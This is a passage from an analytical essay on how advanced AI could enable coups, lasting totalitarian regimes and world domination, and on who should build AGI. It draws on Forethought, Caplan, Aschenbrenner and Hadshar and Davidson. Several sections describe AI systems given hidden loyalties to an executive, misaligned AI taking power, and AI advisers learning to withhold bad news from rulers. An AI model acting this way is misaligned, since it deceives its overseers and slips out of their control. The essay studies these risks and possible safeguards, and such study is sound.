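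More careful builders would still have trouble deciding what the robots should do. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim to have the law on their side. If the robots always deferred to a committee of legal experts, the committee could stage a coup. If they interpreted the law for themselves, they might act on a loophole nobody foresaw. If they followed the intentions of whoever wrote their instructions, the writers would have too much power. Forethought sees dangers in all three designs and recommends testing AI systems on an enormous number of unusual cases before deploying them.

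A leader might also gain total power gradually and without robot soldiers. Governments have many legal powers they seldom use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could prosecute his opponents for every minor offence and leave his supporters alone. He could replace officials who might refuse an order or talk to the press, including those who run elections. If most of the state's revenue came from taxing AI companies, he would also have less reason to keep the public prosperous, a problem seen in countries that depend on natural resources.

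Another route depends on hidden loyalties, where an AI appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. Forethought considers a senior executive at a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary, though it could also be an official or a foreign government. If AI systems do most of the work building their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that the army buys. Inspecting those systems at purchase might then be too late.

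In 2025 it would have been very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without colleagues noticing, and the deception researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to detect. Detection methods should improve too. But outside inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to the model and its training data, so better methods might not help them enough.

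A few people with exclusive access to advanced AI could stage a coup even if the government and the army had not deployed any. Rising costs, faster progress at the leading project and government centralisation could all reduce the number of AI projects. Within each project, security rules might keep the most dangerous capabilities from ordinary employees while executives or senior officials exempted themselves. Automation could also replace the researchers who now need access for their work. The few people who still had access could use the AI to break into military computers, plan a takeover that looked legal, or design weapons and have robots build them in secret. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so someone would notice, but Forethought expects that one project's AI could eventually do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does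 in a decade.

These routes can combine. In one invented scenario, the US government starts a single national AI project in 2030 and appoints Nathan Reeves to run it. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has those systems make all their successors secretly loyal to him, so the state never controls the AI it paid for. The army buys the successors. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, believing he is preventing a disaster.

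A leader could seize power with AI systems that only seemed obedient, then lose it when the systems pursued their own goals. This alignment failure could replace a human dictator with an AI that nobody had chosen.

### Why totalitarian states have changed

A new ruler might eventually need no human support. Strikes would lose their force if AI could do the strikers' work, and he could replace even the allies who had helped him. "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines whether a ruler could keep total power for generations. Caplan says totalitarian governments try to remake human beings according to an official ideology, using a single party, police terror and control of the media, the army and the economy.

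The main totalitarian states did not last long, but Caplan thinks they could have lasted much longer. The Nazis had no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed them. Communist rule was very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and it softened only under new leaders who would not keep sacrificing lives and wealth on the same scale. Totalitarian regimes could survive terrible results, but they had trouble finding a second and third generation of leaders as ruthless as the first.

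Freer countries made that problem worse. Senior officials who travelled or received news from abroad saw that people there were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and might fall so far behind that other countries could remove it at little risk to themselves. The regime needed outside contact to remain strong, even though that contact made its future leaders less reliable.

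A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stop innovating without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help, because it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes are dangerous. Caplan adds that a few totalitarian powers could be nearly as stable if they divided the world among themselves, as in Orwell's *1984*. None would make the others look bad, and they would have more to fear from a breakaway country that became freer than from each other.

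Technology could weaken the check that succession provides, and Caplan regards anything that helps a regime solve its succession problem as the great technological danger. He gives genetic testing as one example, and repeats it in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*. Political orientation is partly inherited, so a regime might use tests to exclude people who were likely to turn against it. Genes predict one person's politics too poorly for this to work well, and an AI that read every official's messages would probably do better.

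These arguments make Caplan suspicious of world government even as a protection against other catastrophes. He quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which international inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking. He argues that the inspectorate might do much harm for little benefit, and that if it became totalitarian, no freer country would be left to undermine it. His objection applies directly to the global policing that Bostrom considers for a vulnerable world. It does not show which danger is greater, since a home-made virus could kill billions before any government became totalitarian.

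In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, Caplan gives an unconditional probability of 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He admits that the question involves "complexity and guesswork". His figure would imply about 0.5% for the first century if the chance of such a government emerging were the same every year, but he does not say that it is, and advanced AI could concentrate much of the risk in a few decades.

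*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, gives a lower figure of below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The two estimates are hard to compare because 80,000 Hours considers regimes that last for many millennia or forever, including those that dominate only a substantial part of the world. Both estimates depend on assumptions rather than measurement, and a reader who doubts those assumptions has little reason to defer to either number.

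### How AI could preserve a regime's goals

In human governments, founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly. They also think people could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

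Digital storage makes it more plausible that a regime could preserve its goals over time, because an AI does not age and the data describing those goals can be copied exactly. Suppose each copy of an instruction independently has a 1% chance of damage between two inspections. If the regime keeps three copies and always restores the version most of them share, it can lose the instruction only if at least two copies are damaged between the same inspections. The chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must be damaged, and the chance falls to about 0.001%. More copies and more frequent inspections reduce it further.

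The arithmetic assumes that each copy fails independently. A saboteur with access to every copy, or a shared design flaw, would defeat the scheme. The written goals would also not cover every new situation. A regime could keep an unchanged copy of its original AI and ask it how to apply the goals, but if that AI had misunderstood the founder, the regime would preserve the misunderstanding too.

Advanced AI could remove a dictatorship's need for a human successor. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who gives an AI control of the army, the surveillance system and the state's computer security, with instructions to keep running them after his death. No vacancy would then open for a reformer like Mikhail Gorbachev, under whom the Soviet Union collapsed. However, dictators, many of whom do not trust their own sons, would have to trust the AI with enough power to overthrow them.

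Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make such an institution possible, but they do not show that anyone will build one, or that its builders would get the goals right on the first attempt. The argument for this idea was also thin for some time. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his main discussion of this was "pretty hand-wavy". At that point he could cite only informal notes by Riedel, who later helped write the lock-in paper.

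### From one country to the whole world

A national police state controls the army, the courts and the streets only inside its borders. Exiles can organise abroad, and other governments can refuse to trade with it or go to war against it. Even a complete coup in one country is therefore only the first step towards a global police state.

The country would also need much better AI than everyone else. Forethought thinks a coup could lead to control of the world only if it happened in the country leading AI development, which was the United States in 2025 and might later be China. A dictator elsewhere could copy his neighbours' surveillance tools and oppress his own people thoroughly, but he would have no obvious way to rule other countries.

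He would then have to use that lead to gain control over states with nuclear weapons. He might disable the weapons, or threaten other governments until they handed over critical systems. Both are harder than suppressing a crowd, because a nuclear state can retaliate if even a small part of its arsenal survives, and because a dictator who is about to gain permanent control gives his enemies a reason to strike early. The Gulf War, which 80,000 Hours cites as evidence that a technological edge can be overwhelming, is a poor guide to defeating a nuclear state because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

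Victory would leave the dictator with billions of people to govern. No empire has come close to ruling the whole world. The British Empire at its peak contained about 25% of the world's land and population, and the Mongols controlled about 20% of the land and 30% of the people. These empires needed local soldiers and officials, who sometimes turned against them. Robots and AI administrators might remove that need, if the dictator could build enough of them. He would also have to monitor scientific work everywhere so that no group could rebuild its strength, and arrange for the system to outlast him.

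A faction could also gain worldwide power without conquest, by capturing an international body. Governments that feared engineered viruses or uncontrolled AI might peacefully give such a body the power to inspect laboratories and punish violations. By the time the faction took over, these governments would already have given up some of their means of resistance. This slower path is a particular risk for people who want a benevolent singleton, because they would be building the institution that the faction needs.

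A global police state is less likely than a national one because every step towards it can fail. But the steps are not independent. If a coup, world domination and permanent control each had an independent one-in-five chance, all three would happen in 0.8% of cases. If the AI lead that made the coup possible raised the chance of each later step to one in two, all three would happen in 5% of cases. These invented numbers show how two people could agree about the danger of a coup and still disagree widely about the danger of a global police state.

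A dictator might never try to rule the world. 80,000 Hours thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by becoming entrenched in one very powerful country. Caplan notes that authoritarian regimes, which demand obedience without trying to remake everyone, have been quite durable. Many provide reasonable prosperity, so their officials can see the outside world without losing faith in the regime. An AI police state of this milder kind could last a long time in one country, even with freer countries around it.

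### Where the takeover could fail

Citizens could also use advanced AI to share information and organise against a dictator, and rival states could use it to match his weapons. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, so its prediction depends on unequal access. In 2025, AI companies were already using models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months would matter far more once AI had sped up research. Governments may also have good reasons to keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public. Ordinary citizens would then face the state with weaker AI and without its robots, data centres or police files. Other great powers would be much better able to resist.

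A ruling group may split before the machines are ready to replace people. Generals whom a president plans to replace still command soldiers, and they have strong reason to object to robots that obey only him. Company executives, judges and rival officials may see the danger too. Forethought's scenarios include several such conflicts, such as a project director against a president and military officers against a civilian government. Such a struggle might leave nobody with total control, but it could also end with one winner who faces fewer opponents. It would matter most during the transition, while people still hold commands, and that period might last only months if AI progress became very fast.

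If one project's software ran most of the army's weapons, a single flaw could disable many of them or let an enemy take them over. A ruler who had dismissed his human experts could not easily check whether his AI advisers served him, their maker or some goal of their own. Totalitarian rulers have had trouble with human advisers too. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was planning to invade, and Caplan explains that subjects of such regimes are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty. An AI would have no career to protect, but it could also learn to withhold bad news if the ruler rewarded it for agreeable answers.

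Failures like these protect people better against a national regime than against a global one, because a global regime has no neighbours to exploit its mistakes. Its subjects would have to wait for a breakdown large enough to destroy its control from within.

### Why safeguards are easier to abandon than competition

Forethought believes that countermeasures could make the risk of AI-enabled coups very low if work on them began immediately. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties into other systems. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders to a large robot force might need approval from several officials, and a court might be able to veto them. A more speculative rule would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. Governments should buy military AI from several independent projects.

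Other measures would make those rules harder to evade. Independent auditors should examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security systems should restrict even chief executives. Engineers could give autonomous weapons an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Auditors, legislators from all major parties and other trusted outsiders should know what the strongest systems can do and have access to many of them.

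Wider access is risky because anyone who can use a cyber weapon can also misuse it. Forethought would therefore make strategic advice widely available, give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical computers, and keep military capabilities within government, overseen by several bodies. It advises against a single centralised project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. Centralisation could reduce racing and protect model weights from theft, but if there were only one project, people outside it might not understand its AI well enough to inspect it.

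Most of these safeguards work only while powerful people keep them. A president can declare an emergency, suspend the joint-approval rule and dismiss the auditors, perhaps sincerely intending to restore them later. But to remove a competitor, such as a foreign government's AI, he has to defeat it, buy it or persuade it to merge, and it can use its own resources to resist. Competitors guard their power out of self-interest, so this check does not depend on the president's restraint.

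Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but argues that they would still help. A government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. Officials may defend rules that give them influence, and it is hard to condemn a safeguard as a burden if it hardly slows anyone down. Many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would never spend years creating one. This last reason is convincing because it does not require a safeguard to withstand a determined attack. The others are weaker once a leader controls the courts that enforce contracts or can threaten the officials who object.

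Competition between a country's AI companies can also disappear, because rising costs may leave only one able to train the best AI, or the government may combine them all into one project. So rivalry between these companies is a weaker check on their own government than foreign rivals are. Foreign rivalry also creates a risk at home, because fear of a rival army is one of the main reasons a government might deploy robot soldiers before anyone has settled whose orders they should refuse.

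## Company, government, coalition or rival state: who should build it

How much competition an AI faces depends partly on who builds it. In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected a small group of careful programmers to do so. Yudkowsky argued that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest people, who were also the most likely to make an AI safe. He expected any rules Congress passed to be unworkable. He also doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly AI and still be something a court could check.

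### Careful programmers or public control

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error. Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. Researchers who wanted to serve humanity might make the breakthroughs, but wealthy organisations would get hold of them by reading published work, hiring the researchers or, in a government's case, seizing the research. Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing five billion dollars, whose owners would set the AIs' goals. Those goals would be profit for a corporation and political and military power for a government. Only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make the owners protect everyone else.

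The next day Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the real danger was an accident. He argued that anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could choose values that represented all humanity, so there was nothing to fight over, while anyone without that ability would lose control of the AI whatever goals they chose. People who fought over its values were therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He found it hard to believe that anyone who understood enough to succeed would use the AI for something as petty as profit or military power.

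That last belief is the weakest part of his reply. A company can employ excellent safety researchers and have an owner who wants to rule, and the researchers' success would then make the owner more dangerous. Yudkowsky had a stronger case when he doubted that officials could inspect an AI's design and tell whether it was safe.

He also challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule that a government could enforce and that would make a good outcome more likely. Hibbard answered on 29 May 2003 that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, must start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. In the strict version of his plan, only a government project could build such machines, though it might include several competing designs. Powerful chips would stop working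 if someone linked too many of them without an inspection certificate, and treaties would ban military use and provide for inspectors to be sent abroad. In a looser version, the government would license private projects and put inspectors in their design teams.

The goal was a poor choice, because an AI that pursued the signs of happiness might learn to produce smiles by any means available. The speed limit would not have lasted, since a single AI chip now reaches roughly 10^15 operations per second. Hibbard's enforcement methods remain much more useful. He reasoned that governments can find large projects because such projects need so many chips and experts, and most later plans for controlling AI development rely on the same fact.

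According to Hibbard's message of 26 May 2003, Goertzel thought the two sides disagreed mainly about speed. If one radical insight could make an AI improve itself very quickly, a few programmers might finish before any agency noticed. If AI advanced gradually, companies and governments would have years to take over the work. So far AI has advanced gradually enough for Hibbard to be right about who would own it, since the leading systems belong to companies that can afford enormous data centres. In 2005 his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* repeated that the institute paid too little attention to politics in the years before superintelligence.

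### Builders who work in secret

In the LessWrong comments on PhilGoetz (2009), *Are you a Democrat singletonian, or a Republican singletonian?*, one reader believed that a singleton friendly to humans in general would be better than extinction, even if someone else built it. Another asked how likely a secretive builder, such as a start-up or a foreign government, was to make its AI friendly to everyone and not just to the builder. Such a builder might refuse both inspection and offers of help, because the risk of sabotage would outweigh the value of the help.

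The second commenter listed what an outsider could do: destroy the project, conquer it and take its technology, ignore it, defend it, or start a competing project. He predicted that most governments and armies would choose to destroy or conquer it. He also thought that satisfying everyone would require so much openness that separate groups would no longer exist. This was one anonymous person's guess, but secrecy does carry a risk that a well-meaning group could easily overlook. If outsiders cannot tell a benevolent project from a hostile one, they have a reason to attack both.

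Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that secrecy would also make the builder more likely to fail. Only the few experts inside a secret project could look for signs that its AI was misaligned, and they would be rushed. They could also decide whom the AI obeys before anyone else knew there was a decision to make.

Openness is also risky, because publishing a method makes it available to every army. But a project could disclose its AI's capabilities, goals and safety test results while keeping the weights and training methods secret. An independent group that refused to disclose even this much would need a great deal of trust from its helpers.

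### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take charge of building AGI. He published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and has since started an investment fund, according to Fortune (2025). In the essay's section *IV. The Project*, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The state would not have to own the companies, and their relationship with it might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin with the Pentagon.

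He calls this a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also argues that a government project is the only sane option. He reasons that superintelligence would be a weapon, and no democracy lets chief executives command its weapons. The US army already has the force to seize power, but courts, laws and centuries-old habits, including generals' readiness to refuse illegal orders, prevent it. He says the special arrangements that AI companies made to govern themselves collapsed at their first test.

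This is a good argument against trusting a chief executive, but it assumes that the old checks would survive the arrival of robot soldiers. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. That would give Congress some control over appointments, but little over an official who already had a superintelligence that obeyed only him.

His second argument is that a private company probably could not stop China from stealing model weights if China made this the top priority of its spies. The government could vet and constantly monitor the researchers, make them work in secure rooms and guard the data centres. But a national project could inherit weaknesses from its suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese-made components in the data centres could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. Taiwan makes most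 of the AI chips, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

Aschenbrenner also thinks only a government could make safety decisions fast enough. For example, tests of a new AI might be ambiguous, and a three-month delay would help to explain them, but intelligence reports show that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Competing companies might be unable to agree on a delay, and an ordinary regulator might need years to write a rule. He is not confident that a government project would handle such a decision well, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

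By 21 May 2026, most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts had come true or were on course, but most of his political ones were off course, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks them. No companies had merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of his deadlines had not yet passed, but his confidence that governments would respond to AI as they did to Covid-19, late but with great force, still looks too high.

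American politicians have discussed milder forms of state control. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and officials reportedly talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. Adam Thierer opposes all such plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026). He argues that competing firms discover which ideas work, whereas officials would pick favourites and decide which uses of AI were acceptable. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. His argument is persuasive if AI remains an industry like earlier ones, but competition cannot show which ideas work once one firm has a decisive strategic advantage.

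### Whether a democracy has to win

Many supporters of a national project accept its dangers because they fear a Chinese victory more. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, claims that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world will be at stake. The argument has three premises: (1) whoever builds superintelligence first can dominate the rest; (2) China could be first; and (3) a democracy would use that power much better than the Chinese Communist Party. If all three are true, a democracy that slows down on its own takes a terrible risk.

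*By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* disputes the third premise. In its scenario, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the training programme decides to keep control of it. As in Forethought's coup scenarios, neither the army nor Congress could then stop him, even though the country was a democracy when the project began. So a democratic builder is better only if its AI cannot be turned against the democracy, and someone would have to ensure this before the AI became strong enough to overpower the government.

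Others doubt that a Chinese victory would be as bad as Aschenbrenner fears. They argue that the party uses censorship and mass surveillance to keep control, and might no longer need them if it could never lose control. It might then pursue the prosperity it says it wants. This is possible, but in Caplan's account of communist rule, secure regimes became milder only after their leaders changed.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique from July 2024, argues that his essay helps create the danger it claims only to describe. If American officials believe a race is inevitable, they will hurry, and Chinese officials who watch them will hurry too. The critique draws on work by Nathan Sears (2023), who found that governments in the twentieth century repeatedly failed to remove threats to all humanity because they treated them as matters of national defence. Defenders of Aschenbrenner reply that each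 side would be tempted to race whatever anyone wrote, because the prize is so large and so easy to seize. Both sides could be right, because an existing temptation to race becomes harder to resist when each government expects the other to race.

### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine a merger in detail in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They compare a centralised project with several competing ones on racing, power and information security.

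A centralised project would have no Western competitor to race against. This may help less than it seems, because teams inside the project can race each other, and regulators could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reasons to examine their competitors' systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell which products are safer.

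Merging Western AI projects could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling all the West's chips might lengthen it, which would give the United States time to pause when its AI first becomes dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. Pausing might be politically harder too, since the government would have justified the merger by the need to beat China.

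Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Several companies with similar systems have the expertise and the incentive to expose one another's wrongdoing, including hidden loyalties. They also have to sell good models to the public or lose customers, while a monopoly could keep its best models for itself. Because there is only one president, his government could work much more closely with one project than with five, making the project less independent. Rules could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, or forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a project with no competitors could drop such rules without going out of business.

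A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security. It would also be a more valuable target, so serious attacks might start earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it might have more staff and buildings for a spy to exploit. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves, such as terrorists, than China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying.

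They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because of the risk from concentrated power. They stress that they could easily be wrong, since only a single project might be secure enough, or regulators might fail to restrain several. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates.

Critics think the whole verdict depends on this figure, because concentrated power is a danger only if people control the AI. If the AI takes over, the number of companies hardly matters. Critics also point out that each additional project is another chance to build a disastrous AI. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of building one, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%. Real projects share methods and can learn from each other's mistakes, so their risks are not independent and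 the true difference would be smaller.

Whether someone should support a merger depends heavily on how likely they think an AI takeover is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a merger reduced the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but added three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put the takeover risk at 10% would oppose the merger, because it would reduce that risk by only two points, but someone who put it at 50% would support the merger, because the reduction would be ten points. Hadshar and Davidson, however, doubt that a merger would reduce the takeover risk much, because they expect it to intensify the race with China. A high estimate of the takeover risk favours a merger only if the merger gives people more time to make the AI safe.

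They also reject Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of companies, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second company could still make a profit. A government can get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies. It could also require the leading company to sell the others the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best model, to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage.

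A single project could also be limited to training the basic model and testing it for dangers. It would then give many private companies access to nearly the best version to adapt and sell. This would keep dangerous training under one point of control while many firms served the public. But the project would still have the strongest model before anyone else, so outsiders would need a way to make sure it handed over what it had promised.

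### A coalition of democracies

Forethought's note on world government considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it rules the world in practice. It argues that a government project would then be better than a company one, because company boards aren't designed to exercise political power. By default, a company's AI would obey either the chief executive or the board, and the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would in effect govern everyone. The note also says the government would probably step in eventually, so a private project could become a hastily set up government one.

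It then argues that several governments would be better than one. If one member of a coalition became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from inside the project. This is an advantage over a purely American project, whose only protection against an American dictator would be American institutions.

The argument for including only democracies is easier to dispute. The United States would probably refuse to give every country an equal say, and pressing for one might lead it to build AGI alone. The note adds, citing a survey, that a worldwide electorate might be more willing to accept authoritarian rule. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving away from rule by one person. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion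 multiplies it by only about ten. This way of counting favors the people inside the coalition. Billions of people outside it would have no vote, and the smaller multiplier is unlikely to reconcile them to that.

The arrangement should be temporary, because people will be better at designing a permanent world government after more thought and with help from AGI. Votes should be weighted so that a hundred small countries cannot outvote much larger ones. Each country's share should be fixed, because if each person had a vote, a country could take control by quickly creating billions of digital citizens. But according to the note, fixed shares could become very unfair as real populations change.

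The reasons for these preferences apply only so far as the first project might become a world government, and the note does not claim that they outweigh everything else. If no project pulls that far ahead, the weakness of company boards matters much less, because governments and competitors can still restrain the company.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns the idea into a draft treaty, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and other countries could join later. Members would pay contractors to build AGI and would not train any other AI with more than 10^27 calculations unless the project approved. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Each founding government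 could shut down the data centres and would hold an encrypted part of the model weights. The AI's instructions would have to prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. The treaty would expire five years after AGI arrived or in 2045, whichever came first, and a permanent arrangement would replace it.

The United States would hold 52% of the voting shares, enough to make ordinary decisions alone, since these would need only a simple majority. The other founders would hold 15% between them, 10% would be set aside for countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its instructions, would need two-thirds of the vote. The United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass these without anyone else's support.

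The draft treaty could give the United States even more power because companies would have no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were left out of the count, the American share of the votes would rise to about 68%, enough to make major decisions alone too. The plan's summary prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The treaty would need to include it for the coalition to be more than an American project with foreign investors.

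The proposal would give the United States shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. If these benefits did not persuade it, its allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to build a competing AI, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. The author thinks such threats are implausible today but would be much more plausible if governments believed that AGI was near. He has become more hesitant about the plan. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that the intelligence explosion will be slower and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. He also worries that the project would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

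### How the choice looks from China

China's stated position is hard to reconcile with an AGI monopoly run by the United States and its allies. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it supports an international governing body within the United Nations framework. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

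These principles suit a country that American export controls have cut off from the best chips, and they do not show what Chinese leaders would do if they had the lead. The initiative also says that AI should always remain under human control, but it does not specify which humans, so an AI that obeyed only the party leadership would comply. Americans who call for a democratic victory can also be suspected of self-interest, since their principles favour their own side too.

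Leading Chinese scientists have publicly shared some Western worries about losing control of AI. In March 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, met Western researchers in Beijing and joined them in a statement on lines that AI development should not cross. Two of these lines were that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and that no AI should unduly increase its own power. Scientists cannot commit their governments, but such statements show that people on both sides can describe the danger in the same words, which any agreement between those governments would require.

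Forethought's draft treaty would invite China to join, though not as a founder. Even if China bought every share open to later members and received the whole reserved portion, it would have 33%, slightly too little to block a major decision that all the founders supported. It would also need permission to train its largest models. In return it would get a share of the profits, access to chips and some influence. The members would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries outside the project. Aschenbrenner suggests a similar bargain, in which the United States shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promises not to attack.

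A Chinese official could reasonably ask what would enforce that promise ten years later, when one side had superintelligence and the other did not. An American would ask the same question if China made the offer. The draft's shutdown switches and divided weights partly protect the founding members, because each can interfere with the project if the others break their word, but China would have neither. Giving China a switch might make the offer fairer and more credible, but the US would then have to trust China not to use it.

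### Deterrence and an agreed halt

States might prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, rather than choose who should. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because every government would know this, none would try.

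The reasoning resembles the 2009 prediction on LessWrong. If a rival's project succeeds, the rival can dominate its competitors, and if its builders lose control of the AI, everyone is in danger. An attack may be the best response in both cases. A crash programme like Aschenbrenner's could therefore provoke an attack that would end it.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. No similar event marks the moment when an AI project becomes intolerable, and in an intelligence explosion that moment might pass within weeks. A state could also hide its progress or keep copies of its model's weights in many places, so destroying one data centre might achieve little. A government that misjudged a rival's progress might start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Deterrence would be safer if each side could see what the other was doing, which is one more reason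 to distrust secret projects.

It would also do little for the independent group. A great power can threaten to retaliate if someone attacks its data centres, but a private group cannot, and it depends on its government for protection. The closer the group came to success, the more likely its own government would be to seize the project and a foreign government to sabotage it.

An agreed halt would remove the need for these threats. Yudkowsky rejected the idea in 2001 because it assumed a unity that humanity did not have. He argued that even if most countries complied, computers would keep improving, and the first AI would belong to a state or faction that ignored the ban and probably cared less about safety. By 2023, when training the leading models required huge numbers of specialised chips, he had changed his mind and was calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

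A halt is easier to enforce than it seemed in 2001, because very few factories can produce the most advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. The treaty for an international project would need inspectors to find unauthorised training, and a halt could use the same inspectors. A halt would also be easier to present as fair, since the United States and China would give up the same thing and neither would have to trust the other with a monopoly. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so the limit on calculations would have to keep falling, and inspectors would eventually have to search much smaller sites.

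If inspectors could enforce a halt, the independent group, the army and the foreign government would all have to stop building the AI. Someone could then refuse to help the group without risking that one of its rivals would build it first.

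## What history shows about monopolies of power

The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for helping one builder to forestall a worse one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Szilard and many of the physicists who later worked on the bomb were refugees from Europe. Many of them would have preferred that nobody have such a weapon, but they thought a German monopoly would be far worse than an American one.

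### A race against a rival that had dropped out

The Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost roughly two billion dollars. The fear that Germany would build a bomb first was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the physicists kept only a modest research programme. The Allies had no good evidence of this until November 1944, when American investigators read a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

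The Manhattan Project did not slow down when the threat of a German atomic bomb disappeared. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory for that reason at the end of 1944, and historians know of no other scientist there who did. In a memoir published in 1985, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which hardly anyone had feared as a nuclear rival.

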